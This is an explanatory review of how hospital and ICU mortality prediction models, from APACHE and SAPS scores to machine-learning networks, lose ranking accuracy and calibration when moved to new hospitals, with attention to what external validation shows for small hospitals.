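# Mortality prediction models in small hospitals and clinics: why accuracy is lost and what external validation shows

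## What do hospital mortality models predict, and how is their accuracy measured?

A hospital mortality model is a formula or computer program that uses data about a patient to estimate the chance that the patient will die, usually before leaving hospital. The best-known models were developed from the early 1980s onwards in intensive care units (ICUs), the wards for a hospital's sickest patients. ICUs have many staff per patient and monitor everyone continuously, so they produce far more measurements than ordinary wards. Those measurements are now stored in the electronic health record (EHR), which also holds a patient's tests, diagnoses, treatments and visits at one provider or network. Software can use them to calculate a risk without anyone filling in a form.

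Researchers have built most of these models on records from large hospitals or hospital networks. A common claim is that the models often lose accuracy when another hospital, especially a small one, uses them. Accuracy can be measured in several ways, and a model can get much worse on one measure without getting worse on another.

Studies also differ in which deaths they count. The usual outcome is in-hospital death, meaning death before discharge. Some studies count only deaths in the ICU, and others count any death within 30 days. The choice can matter a good deal at a small hospital that transfers its sickest patients to a bigger centre, because those patients left the small hospital alive even if they die at the bigger one.

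### From point scores to machine learning

The oldest family of models still in wide use is APACHE, short for Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation. Its second version, *APACHE II* (1985), gives points for the worst values of 12 routine physiological measurements over 24 hours, for age and for previous health, with a total between 0 and 71. In the Merck Manuals' *Acute Physiologic Assessment and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II Scoring System*, a patient gets points for chronic illness only if the organ trouble or weakened immunity preceded the admission, so scoring requires some of the patient's history. Among 5,815 ICU admissions at 13 hospitals, higher totals were closely associated with higher death rates.

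*A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)* (1993) used data from 13,152 patients in 137 ICUs across 12 countries to develop a score based on 17 variables. Twelve are physiological, and the others are age, type of admission (planned surgery, unplanned surgery or medical) and three underlying diseases: AIDS, metastatic cancer and blood cancer. A formula converts the score into a probability of dying in hospital without requiring a primary diagnosis. *Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) IV* (2006) presents a model that needs more information, including the admission diagnosis. It was developed from 110,558 admissions to ICUs in 45 US hospitals using logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

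Intensive-care specialists drew up the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to describe how badly a patient's organs are working, rather than to predict death. They did so at a 1994 meeting in Versailles, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, heart and circulation, brain, and kidneys. The total is not a probability, but it tracks the risk of death, and researchers routinely use it as a mortality predictor. A 2025 revision is based on 3.34 million patient encounters in 1,319 ICUs in nine countries, according to *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*.

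Machine-learning models make the same kind of prediction from more inputs, with fewer assumptions about how those inputs combine. Some average or chain together many small decision trees; others are neural networks that process a patient's measurements hour by hour. They can capture curved relationships (both a very low and a very high temperature are bad signs) and inputs that matter only in combination. The older and newer methods overlap. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, 2018) used plain logistic regression on 82 inputs that a program extracted from the record, most of them from the first 24 hours in the ICU. Researchers have also automated the older scores. *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* describes a program that computes SOFA from patient records, using data from the Karolinska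 University Hospitals in Sweden. Part of the motivation was that human raters disagree with one another.

Mortality models can use vital signs, such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation. They can also use laboratory tests, such as creatinine for the kidneys, bilirubin for the liver and lactate for poor circulation. Other inputs include treatments, such as mechanical ventilation, dialysis and drugs that raise blood pressure, as well as diagnoses and earlier history, such as past admissions and long-standing illness. A heart rate means much the same thing in any hospital, but treatments reflect the staff's choices and equipment as well as the patient's condition, and a history covers only the time the provider has known the patient. Johnson and colleagues left treatments out of their model.

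The developers of APACHE II intended it for groups of patients, to compare ICUs, study the use of resources and sort patients by severity in trials of new therapies. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, note that SAPS and APACHE are still used mainly to judge quality of care, track resources and adjust cost comparisons for how sick the patients were. Their paper focuses on a newer use, in which a prediction informs decisions about one patient's care. This use is more demanding because errors that cancel out across a thousand patients in a comparison between ICUs can still mislead a decision about a single patient.

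### Which small sites, and whose data

Most clinics have no ICU, so they have no patients for an ICU mortality model to assess. In practice, the question of accuracy concerns small community and rural hospitals, along with clinics attached to a network, whose records may supply patient history to the network's models. The American Hospital Association (2025) counted 1,796 rural community hospitals in the United States in 2023. Of these, 476 had at most 24 staffed beds of any type, and another 713 had between 25 and 49. *Racial & ethnic disparities in geographic access to critical care* reports 3,114 ICU locations and 70,736 adult ICU beds nationwide in 2018, an average of about 23 beds per location.

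Much of the published research relies on two public datasets. One of them, MIMIC (the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), comes from a single teaching hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* uses MIMIC-IV version 3.1 to examine the first ICU admissions of 64,015 adults between 2008 and 2022, of whom 7.2% died in the ICU.

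The eICU Collaborative Research Database is much broader. It holds 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, all in a Philips programme in which remote staff help monitor ICU patients. It includes small hospitals. *Impact of concordant ICU triage on hospital mortality*, which also uses eICU, found that every hospital in its sample with fewer than 100 beds had only one type of ICU, while most with more than 500 beds had three or more.

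eICU covers many hospitals, but researchers often exclude the smaller ones from their analyses. Johnson and colleagues removed every hospital with fewer than 500 eligible stays, which left 46. Singh and colleagues kept 179 hospitals but compared only the ten with the most stays. Both choices make statistical sense, since a handful of deaths is too few to measure a model's accuracy reliably. But a finding from eICU may therefore contain little or no information about a hospital with six ICU beds.

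### Ranking patients: AUROC

The most widely reported measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Patient | Outcome | Predicted risk | Same risk, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
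| A | Died | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | Died | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | Survived | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| D | Survived | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| E | Survived | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Pairing each of the two patients who died with each of the three survivors gives six pairs. Patient A ranks above all three survivors, which gives three correct pairs. Patient B ranks above D and E but below C, which gives two more. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

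Halving every risk, as in the last column, does not change the order of the patients, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But patient A's predicted risk of dying falls from 60% to 30%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point with a cancer model. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 does not change the AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then not qualify for advanced surgery. They defend AUROC as a clear measure of ranking but insist that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

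The established scores do well by this measure. SAPS II reached 0.88 on the patients used to develop it and 0.86 on a separate group set aside for testing, and APACHE IV reached 0.88. SOFA, which was not designed to predict mortality, does less well, with 0.77 for the original version and 0.79 for the revised one.

Machine learning appears to do better still. Pradhan, Shekhar and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems* and found AUROC gains of 0.04 to 0.19 over the conventional scores. That range deserves some caution because most of the advantage was measured at the hospital where the model was developed. By the review's own description, seven of the ten studies each used data from one hospital, and four of those seven used only MIMIC. The review classifies MIMIC as "multicenter", so its comparison of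 single-hospital with multi-hospital results is of little use.

A model's AUROC also depends on which patients it is tested on. In the MIMIC study of SOFA-2, the score had an AUROC of 0.85 among patients aged 18 to 44 and 0.72 among those aged 75 and over in the same hospital.

### Getting the risk right: calibration

Halving the risks damaged the model's calibration, which is how closely its predicted risks match observed death rates. The simplest measure of calibration is the standardized mortality ratio (SMR), the number of observed deaths divided by the number predicted. The predicted number is the sum of all patients' predicted risks. An SMR above 1 means that more patients died than the model predicted. If 1,000 patients have an average predicted risk of 10% and 100 of them die, the SMR is 1. Halving the predicted risks lowers the predicted number of deaths to 50 and raises the SMR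 to 2.

Hospitals and regulators use the SMR to judge ICUs, assuming that the model is right, while researchers use it to judge models, assuming that care at the hospital is about average. This causes confusion because an SMR of 1.3 at a small hospital might mean poor care or a model that underestimates the risk of that hospital's patients, and the SMR alone doesn't show which. Le Gall and colleagues (2005), who were concerned with benchmarking, set out to improve SAPS II because the available models had become outdated, and an outdated model gives an unreliable SMR.

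EuroSCORE is a model that predicts in-hospital death after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how its predictions became less accurate over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die and 4.1% did, an SMR of about 0.73. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, more than twice the 2.8% who died, an SMR of about 0.37. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 over the decade with no steady decline, so monitoring AUROC alone would not have revealed the growing overprediction.

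Totals can also come out right while individual risks are wrong, and the calibration slope is there to catch this. To compute it, a statistician converts each predicted risk p into its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on that one number:

log-odds of death = a + b × (log-odds of predicted risk)

The slope, b, is 1 when the predictions are spread out correctly. When it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, so the model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones.

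If the slope b is 0.5 and the intercept a is 0, the true log-odds of death are half the predicted log-odds. A predicted risk of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Halving the log-odds means taking the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or a true risk of 75%. By the same arithmetic, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 25%. For 100 patients at each predicted risk, the model predicts 100 deaths (90 plus 10), and 100 occur (75 plus 25). The SMR is therefore 1, even though the low-risk patients die at two and a half times the predicted rate.

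A slope that low does occur in practice. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues cites a model of in-hospital death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. Its pooled slope was 0.50, its ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.65 and its AUROC was 0.77. The death ratio varied so much between places that its plausible range for a new site ran from 0.23, a gross overestimate of deaths, to 1.89, a serious underestimate.

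Calibration is easier to fix than ranking. In recalibration, a hospital fits the short equation above to its own patients and uses it to shift and rescale the model's predictions. This keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. When Johnson and colleagues recalibrated a model on more and more patients from one hospital, its AUROC stayed at 0.849.

### Acting on a prediction

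To use a model as an alarm, a ward has to pick a threshold, the predicted risk above which staff act. Three further measures describe the model's accuracy at that threshold. Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the model flagged in advance. Specificity is the share of survivors it did not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who died.

With a threshold of 20%, the model in the five-patient example flags A, B and C. Sensitivity is 2 out of 2, specificity is 2 out of 3, and positive predictive value is 2 out of 3. With the halved risks and the same threshold, the model flags only A, and sensitivity drops to 1 out of 2. Poor calibration makes the model miss patient B, who died, even though the AUROC is still 0.83.

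*Prognostic Performance of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment*, a study of ICU patients with suspected infection, reports a sensitivity of 71.2% and a specificity of 72.9% for a SOFA cut-off of 6.5 points, but a positive predictive value of only 27.2%. These figures imply that roughly 125 of every 1,000 patients died. The cut-off flagged about 89 of those 125, but also about 237 (27%) of the 875 survivors, so almost three in four flagged patients survived. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common death is, so it falls when a model with the same sensitivity and specificity is used where fewer patients die.

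The study used the cut-off that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a common practice. Van Calster and colleagues argue against this in their 2024 guidance, and they seem right. Adding the two treats a missed death and a false alarm as equally bad, which is almost never true in medicine. The threshold should instead be based on the consequences of these errors. Acting at a predicted risk of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each correct one, and clinicians can judge whether that is acceptable for the action in question. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend reporting the AUROC, a plot of predicted against observed risk, a plot of how predictions are distributed among those with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, which counts correct alarms and subtracts false ones using the weight implied by the threshold. The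 mortality literature does not yet meet this standard. Pradhan and colleagues could not pool calibration results across their ten studies because the studies reported them too differently.

### Internal, temporal and external validation

All these numbers depend on which patients the researchers used to test the model. Internal validation uses patients from the hospitals that supplied the development data. The simplest method sets aside a random portion of them for testing before the model is fitted. Cross-validation repeats this with a different portion each time, and bootstrapping refits the model on many random resamples of the data. Internal validation can show that a model's accuracy is not limited to the patients used to fit it. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* reviews literature in which internal validation is the minimum requirement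 and experts discourage using a single random split.

Temporal validation tests a model on later patients from the same hospitals where it was developed. It can detect the effects of changes in treatment and in the kinds of patients admitted, as EuroSCORE's history shows. The APACHE IV study tested 7- and 14-year-old versions of APACHE III on its new data. Their ability to rank patients by risk was almost the same, but the older the version, the more it overestimated deaths. Temporal validation reveals little about how a model would perform with a different building, laboratory or record-keeping habits, because these stay largely the same within a hospital.

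Some statisticians count temporal tests as external validation. For a hospital considering someone else's model, the more useful definition is narrower, a test of the finished model on patients from hospitals that contributed no data to it. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* distinguishes geographical validation, at other hospitals or in other countries, from domain validation, in a different kind of patient or care setting. It notes that the test is stronger the more its patients differ from those used to develop the model. Testing a large teaching hospital's model at another large teaching hospital is geographical validation, while testing it at a rural hospital with a handful of ICU beds is closer to both kinds at once.

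By this standard, the published accuracy figures for the classic scores are weaker evidence than they look. The SAPS II team divided its 13,152 patients at random, and the APACHE IV team fitted its model on a random 60% of patients and tested it on the rest. Test and development patients came from the same ICUs, so the AUROCs of 0.86 for SAPS II and 0.88 for APACHE IV are both internal results, even though the data came from dozens of hospitals. Tests at hospitals that had no part in development tend to give somewhat lower figures. When Singh and colleagues moved models between large eICU hospitals, the median drop in AUROC was about 0.02, with a wide spread.

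## How much accuracy do these models lose at a new hospital?

Few published models have been externally validated. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) found 572 studies, published up to December 2023, of machine-learning models that warn of death, sepsis, kidney injury or other sudden deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (15%) included external validation, though the share rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% in 2022. Of the 329 studies that predicted death, 41 (12%) included it.

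On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital than at the hospital whose data was used to build the model (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). A loss of this size would lower a model's AUROC from 0.85 to about 0.81. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. Models that predicted death lost about as much as models that predicted other outcomes.

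If half the losses exceed 0.05, the median loss must be close to 0.05, which is more than the average. The average is probably lower because the team's statistical method gives extreme results little weight and allows for chance variation in small samples. Together, the two figures suggest a typical loss of 0.04 to 0.05. Rockenschaub and colleagues also describe the loss as a relative decrease of 7–23%, without showing the calculation. A fall of 0.037 from 0.85 is only about 4%, but it is about 11% of the 0.35 by which 0.85 exceeds random guessing, so they probably calculated the decrease in a similar way. The 7–23% figure does not mean that 7–23% of patients get a wrong prediction.

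The review's main weakness is that its evidence comes from few hospitals. Of the 84 studies, 70 used MIMIC or eICU, and 36 used no other data. Researchers tested models on MIMIC in 29 studies and on eICU in 35, so the "new hospital" was usually either one Boston teaching hospital (MIMIC) or one American network (eICU).

The review also had to rely on AUROC, because too few studies reported other measures in a comparable way. AUROC can hide poor performance at a new hospital, as an example from Rockenschaub and colleagues shows. In a 2019 contest to predict sepsis, AUROCs fell only mildly at a hospital the contestants had not seen, but on a measure that rewards timely warnings, the models scored worse there than if they had made no predictions.

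Two biases affect the average loss in opposite directions. When a study compared several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that scored best at the hospital where it was developed. Selecting the best performer inflates its original score, so some of the loss would have appeared even with new patients from the same hospital. But teams that planned an external test may have built more robust models from the start. If so, the reviewers note, most models, which were never tested externally, could lose more accuracy.

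### Ten American hospitals, tested in pairs

Singh and colleagues ran a more controlled test within eICU. Every model was a logistic regression on the same 14 inputs, which were those of SAPS II without the three underlying diseases. They drew 1,631 stays from each of their ten hospitals so that no model had more data than another. They fitted a model at each hospital, tested it at the other nine, and repeated the procedure with 100 random draws.

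The median AUROC at the new hospital was 0.801, and the middle half of results lay between 0.778 and 0.832. The median loss was about 0.02, but AUROC fell by 0.065 or more in a quarter of the results and rose by 0.032 or more in another quarter.

The median calibration slope was 0.853, and the middle half of the slopes fell between 0.725 and 0.983. If the slope is the only error, patients with a predicted risk of 5% have an actual risk of about 7.5% at a slope of 0.853 and nearly 11% at a slope of 0.725.

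Moving to another hospital only partly explains why the models' predictions were too extreme there. The calibration slope was typically just 0.07 lower at the new hospital than at the original one, so the predictions were already somewhat too extreme for the original hospital's patients. At the death rates common in this database, 1,631 stays include roughly 60 to 150 deaths, which is not many for fitting a model with 14 inputs.

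Models built at hospital 73, which had the most stays in the database, performed poorly elsewhere. They typically lost 0.087 in AUROC and 0.31 in calibration slope at other hospitals. Hospital 73 had a lower death rate than the others, and differences in patient mix may explain much of the loss.

Singh and colleagues also compared false negative rates, the share of deaths a model fails to flag, between African American, Hispanic and Asian patients as one group and all other patients as the second. They set the threshold for a flag at the death rate of the hospital where the model was to be used. The two groups' rates typically differed by 9 percentage points, and the middle half of differences lay between 5 and 17 points. Which group had the higher rate varied across pairs of hospitals.

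Small numbers probably account for some of these differences. One hospital had only 74 minority patients. At ordinary death rates, three to seven of them would have died, so a single missed death would change the false negative rate by 14 to 33 percentage points. Even so, the differences did not follow the pattern of AUROC or calibration, so a hospital that checks only those two measures could miss a real disparity.

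The losses shrank when Singh and colleagues grouped hospitals into four US regions and moved models between regions. The median AUROC hardly changed, at 0.804, but the median loss was only 0.001 and the median slope rose to 0.968. The typical difference in false negative rates between the racial groups fell to 4 points. The wider mix of hospitals may have helped, but each regional model was also trained on 5,000 stays, three times as many as before, and these results can't be used to tell which mattered. Testing on a whole region also averages out differences between individual hospitals, which narrows the spread of results even if the models are no better.

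The part most relevant to small hospitals is a supplementary analysis that grouped hospitals by number of beds and teaching status as well as region. The only result from it in the main text is that the inconsistencies between racial groups persisted. The main text doesn't include whether AUROC or calibration worsened more at hospitals with few beds. Size, teaching status and region together explained some, but not all, of the differences between hospitals' data.

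Singh and colleagues tested whether a general statistical measure of the distance between two hospitals' datasets could predict the loss of accuracy. Every pair of hospitals differed significantly, but the size of the difference correlated only weakly with the loss.

### One model at many unfamiliar hospitals

A hospital that adopts a model often gets one built on data from many hospitals. To test this situation, Johnson and colleagues fitted one model to data from half of their 46 eICU hospitals and applied it at each of the other 23. Cross-validation within the first half gave an AUROC of 0.854 and an SMR of 0.998, very close to the ideal SMR of 1. At the new hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 and the SMR from 0.56 to 1.43.

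On average the model did slightly worse than cross-validation suggested, though in the paper's words "not by an impractical amount". For any one hospital, the spread between hospitals matters more than the average. Johnson and colleagues gave no margins of error for individual hospitals, and these must be wide at the smaller ones. A hospital with 500 stays and a death rate of 8% has 40 deaths. If the model's true AUROC there is 0.85, the measured value will usually fall between 0.77 and 0.93 by chance alone. The best result could therefore be mostly luck, but luck is not a good explanation for a result as low as 0.688.

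The SMRs are weaker evidence. With 40 expected deaths, the SMR will usually fall between about 0.7 and 1.3 even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Among 23 hospitals of that size, extremes of 0.56 and 1.43 are only somewhat wider than chance would produce, and some of the remaining difference could reflect quality of care. Johnson and colleagues also tried rescaling the inputs to each new hospital's own averages, but this made no noticeable difference.

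Their second experiment compared a borrowed model with a locally built one at hospital 73, whose own models performed poorly at other hospitals in the later study by Singh and colleagues. They set aside 500 of its patients for testing and added the rest in batches of 200. After each batch, they recalibrated the borrowed model and built a new local one from all the patients added so far. The borrowed model's AUROC stayed at 0.849, while the local model's rose from 0.614 with 200 patients to 0.796 with 2,400. The low starting value is unsurprising for a model with 82 inputs and so few patients. Results were similar at two other hospitals.

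The paper says that the local model at first overpredicted deaths because its SMR was above 1, but an SMR above 1 means that more patients died than the model predicted. This error does not affect the more important AUROC result, which shows that even after 2,400 patients, a model built elsewhere would have ranked the hospital's patients better than the local model did.

### Which comparison shows the loss

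Comparing a model's accuracy on its original data with its accuracy at a new hospital can mislead, because the new hospital's patients may be easier or harder to rank by risk. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, recommend also training a model on the new hospital's data to see what accuracy was achievable there. In their example, a sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC, while a model trained on MIMIC reached 0.824 on MIMIC. The eICU model therefore fell short by 0.055 on MIMIC, even though it scored higher there than on eICU.

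One study tested neural networks that predict death in the ICU, using 188,821 stays from four databases: MIMIC-IV, eICU, AmsterdamUMCdb (from Amsterdam's university hospital) and HiRID (from the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland). Networks trained and tested within one database had AUROCs between 0.842 and 0.861. Networks trained on three databases and tested on the fourth had AUROCs of 0.833 on MIMIC-IV, 0.827 on eICU, 0.819 on AmsterdamUMCdb and 0.791 on HiRID. These were lower than the local networks' AUROCs by 0.028 on MIMIC-IV and 0.051 on HiRID. The paper also reports a much larger loss, 0.21, but that was for predicting kidney injury, so it is little guide to mortality models.

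The results of this comparison are much the same as the review's, despite the different baseline. Its calibration curves also show that the networks trained on the other databases often overestimated risk. Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude that models often need recalibration even where they still rank patients by risk well.

### From one country to another

Losses were larger in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), which used data from MIMIC-IV in Boston and a university hospital in Dresden, Germany. The researchers trained six kinds of model on each dataset and tested them on the other. The models used 28 inputs, mostly vital signs and laboratory results from the first 24 hours. Treatments and reasons for admission were left out because they vary more between hospitals. The AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.12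 when models trained in Dresden were tested in Boston, and by 0.06 to 0.10 in the other direction.

Logistic regression lost the least accuracy in both directions between Dresden and Boston, and a neural network lost the most. A model that loses little is not necessarily the best choice, since it may have started with lower accuracy. A model of medium complexity, which fits a separate curve to each input and adds the curves together, had the highest AUROC at the new hospital. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees in sequence, had the highest AUROCs at the hospital where they were trained (0.897 in Dresden and 0.885 in Boston), but not at the new hospital in either direction.

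The input ranges at the two hospitals overlapped by more than 90%. Bohlen and colleagues note that such overlap generally suggests a model is likely to transfer well, so checking it in advance would have been misleading. Both sites are large university hospitals, and the study did not assess calibration.

Bohlen and colleagues also tested how many Dresden patients were needed before models did better without the Boston data. They trained one set of models on a growing number of Dresden patients and another on the same patients plus 55,832 samples from MIMIC-IV, the Boston dataset. The logistic regression trained only on Dresden patients overtook the one trained on both datasets at about 500 patients. The medium-complexity model did so at 1,250 and boosted trees at 4,250.

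This seems to conflict with the result from Johnson and colleagues, whose local logistic regression was still less accurate than the borrowed model after 2,400 patients. But the borrowed model in that American study came from 23 hospitals in the same country and the same remote-monitoring programme as the target, while the extra data in the German study came from a single foreign hospital. The American model also had 82 inputs, so it needed more patients to fit. Outside data seem to be more useful when they come from many hospitals similar to the target, though two experiments are limited evidence.

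### A collapse in Amsterdam

The worst transfer is in a study of a neural network built on MIMIC-IV. The network uses 48 hours of data on 16 inputs: the measurements behind SOFA, plus age, type of admission and a score for chronic illness. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) first tested it unchanged on three other databases. Its AUROC was 0.489 on the Amsterdam data, no better than guessing. It was 0.834 on eICU and 0.868 on HiRID, even though HiRID lacked five of the 16 inputs and the researchers had to fill them with constants.

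Pardo and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in accuracy to real differences in patients and measurement practices. They checked that each input had the same meaning and units in every database, and they note that retraining the model on Amsterdam patients restored its accuracy.

That explanation may be right, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Retraining would also have fixed a technical mismatch in how the data were fed to the model. The retrained versions received inputs rescaled to local values, while the frozen one kept the Boston scaling, so the comparison changed both the training and the scaling. Amsterdam's patients are also not unusually hard to rank, since the 2023 networks trained on the other three databases reached 0.819 there. It would be surprising if a model that uses blood pressure, consciousness and kidney function learned nothing in Boston that applies to Dutch patients.

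After Pardo and colleagues retrained the model, its AUROCs were between 0.955 and 0.986, the highest in any of these studies. These results come from internal validation, so they don't show how well a model works when it is first used at a new hospital. Pardo and colleagues retrained the model on about 80% of the stays in each database (6,609 in Amsterdam and 62,265 in eICU) and tested it on the remaining 20%. For eICU, they split the data by stay and not by hospital, so the same hospitals supplied both training and test patients.

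The test was also easy because the model used the last 48 hours of each ICU stay, so it had to distinguish patients who were about to die from patients who were about to leave the ICU. When Pardo and colleagues ended the 48-hour window a day earlier, the AUROC fell to between 0.824 and 0.906. When they ended it three days earlier, the AUROC was between 0.729 and 0.789. The frozen model's figures of 0.834 and 0.868 come from the same final 48 hours, so they are also higher than we could expect from an early-warning system.

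Retraining the Boston model had a modest advantage over training a new network only on local data. The new networks had median AUROCs of 0.933 to 0.971, but on three of the four databases, one training run failed, with AUROCs as low as 0.61. Retraining the Boston model avoided these failures.

### A model that held up better

*Real-time machine learning model to predict short-term mortality in critically ill patients* (Lim, Gim and colleagues, 2024) gives a counter-example, a model built at one hospital that stayed accurate on three foreign databases. The model was developed at Seoul National University Hospital and uses nine vital signs, 16 laboratory results, age and the time since measurements were last taken. It estimates the risk of death within 24 hours and updates the estimate throughout the stay.

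The model's AUROC was 0.964 on later patients from the same hospital. Without retraining, it was 0.890 on an earlier version of MIMIC, 0.886 on eICU and 0.870 on the Amsterdam data. Lim and colleagues describe this performance as "reliably maintained". The scores are high, but the losses of 0.074 to 0.094 are about twice the average loss in the 2025 review.

The test design raised all four scores because the positive examples came from the last 24 hours before a death and the negative examples came only from patients who survived. The model never had to distinguish a dying patient's last day from the days before it, as a real-time alarm must.

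Lim and colleagues also tested the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a point score designed for general wards. Its AUROC was 0.866 in Seoul, but 0.746 on MIMIC, 0.798 on eICU and 0.819 on the Amsterdam data. NEWS was not fitted to the Seoul patients, so overfitting cannot explain its fall. The foreign patients were probably harder to rank by risk, or their records contained less of the information that both methods needed. The same cause probably explains some of the new model's loss. The new model's AUROC was still well above that of NEWS on every dataset, though the gap in Amsterdam was only 0.05.

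The AUROC is a poor measure of the extra work for staff. At a sensitivity of 89%, the model raised 2.3 alarms per bed per day in Seoul. The rate was more than twice as high on MIMIC, more than three times as high on the Amsterdam data and more than four times as high on eICU. Lim and colleagues consider this acceptable because the rate stayed below ten a day, but a nurse with several patients would have to handle the alarms from every bed and might disagree.

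### Typical losses and the spread around them

In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026) built a model for patients with strokes, brain injuries and other severe neurological illness using MIMIC-IV, and tested it on 5,236 eICU patients. The AUROC fell from 0.841 to 0.801, almost exactly the average loss in the review.

| Study | Where the model moved | AUROC after the move | Change in AUROC |
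|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Between single eICU hospitals | 0.801 (median) | −0.018 (median) |
| Johnson and colleagues | From 23 eICU hospitals to 23 others | 0.688 to 0.933 | −0.166 to +0.079 |
| Cheng and colleagues | MIMIC-IV to eICU | 0.801 | −0.040 |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Between Dresden and Boston | Varied by model | −0.06 to −0.12 |
| Lim and colleagues | Seoul to MIMIC, eICU and Amsterdam | 0.870 to 0.890 | −0.074 to −0.094 |
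| Pardo and colleagues, frozen model | MIMIC-IV to eICU, HiRID and Amsterdam | 0.834, 0.868 and 0.489 | −0.108, −0.074 and −0.453 |

The last row shows the change from an AUROC of 0.942 on MIMIC-IV. That figure is too high because many of the test patients were also in the original training data, so the losses in that row are somewhat too large.

In the table, models developed and tested within the United States typically lose 0.02 to 0.04, while models tested in a new country lose 0.06 or more. The change of country may not be the only reason for the larger losses. Each model tested abroad was developed at a single hospital, and most were more flexible than the logistic regressions in the eICU studies. Two of them also scored very high at their original hospital because the tests there used data from shortly before death, so they had more accuracy to lose. The American losses may also be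 lower than usual, since all the eICU hospitals belong to one monitoring programme.

Most mortality models still rank patients far better than chance at a new hospital, and Amsterdam is the only complete collapse among these studies. But the published AUROC is a poor guide to the AUROC a particular hospital will get. About half of the results in the review were worse by more than 0.05, and Johnson and colleagues found differences of more than 0.2 between hospitals using the same model. It is reasonable to say that these models "often fail to transfer" in this sense, as long as that isn't taken to mean that they stop working.

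### Does calibration suffer more than ranking?

AUROC and calibration have no common unit, so their declines can't be compared directly. We can compare how often each goes badly wrong, and by that measure calibration looks more fragile. Cheng and colleagues' model had a calibration slope of 0.84 on the eICU patients, which they call acceptable and which is close to the median of 0.853 that Singh and colleagues found. But at the threshold they had fixed in advance on MIMIC-IV, about 70% of the patients flagged as high-risk survived. They conclude that the model must not be the sole basis for limiting treatment.

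Older point scores also lose accuracy at new hospitals. *External Validation of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score-3* (López-Marquez, Álvarez-Maldonado and Cerón-Díaz, 2026) tested SAPS-3, a successor to SAPS II, on 5,033 ICU patients in Mexico. The score predicted 1,560 deaths, but 1,211 occurred, a standardized mortality ratio (SMR) of 0.78. The admissions ran from 2009 to 2024, so the age of the score may have contributed as much to the overprediction as the change of country.

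Lim and colleagues found that calibration error, a summary of the gap between predicted and observed risk, rose from 0.146 in Seoul to between 0.199 and 0.254 elsewhere. The increase is more informative than the values themselves, which are hard to interpret. Read as an ordinary average gap, 0.146 would mean that predictions were off by about 15 percentage points. The paper reports that the model tended to underestimate risk, but only 1–2% of the data points came shortly before a death, so the average underestimate could not have exceeded 1–2 points.

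A model can be poorly calibrated even on patients from the databases it was trained on. The network that Pardo and colleagues retrained had some of the highest AUROCs in this literature, but its calibration slopes were between 2.78 and 3.53 on patients from the databases used to retrain it. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close together. On eICU, with a slope of 3.21 and an intercept of 3.24, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of about 2%, and a predicted risk of 30% to about 63%. The likely cause is the training method, which gave extra weight to deaths because they were rare. Pardo and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model on 6 to 12 months of a hospital's own admissions and checking it every quarter afterwards.

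There is much less evidence on calibration than on ranking. The 2025 review could not average calibration results, and the Dresden study did not measure calibration. Moving a model does not always harm its calibration, since a quarter of the calibration slopes that Singh and colleagues measured at new hospitals were 0.983 or higher.

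## What has been found when they were tested in small hospitals?

Researchers measured most of these losses at large hospitals. Tests at small hospitals are rare, and the few done so far do not show a consistently larger loss of ranking accuracy. Calibration looks like the bigger problem, partly because a small hospital has little patient data for correcting it.

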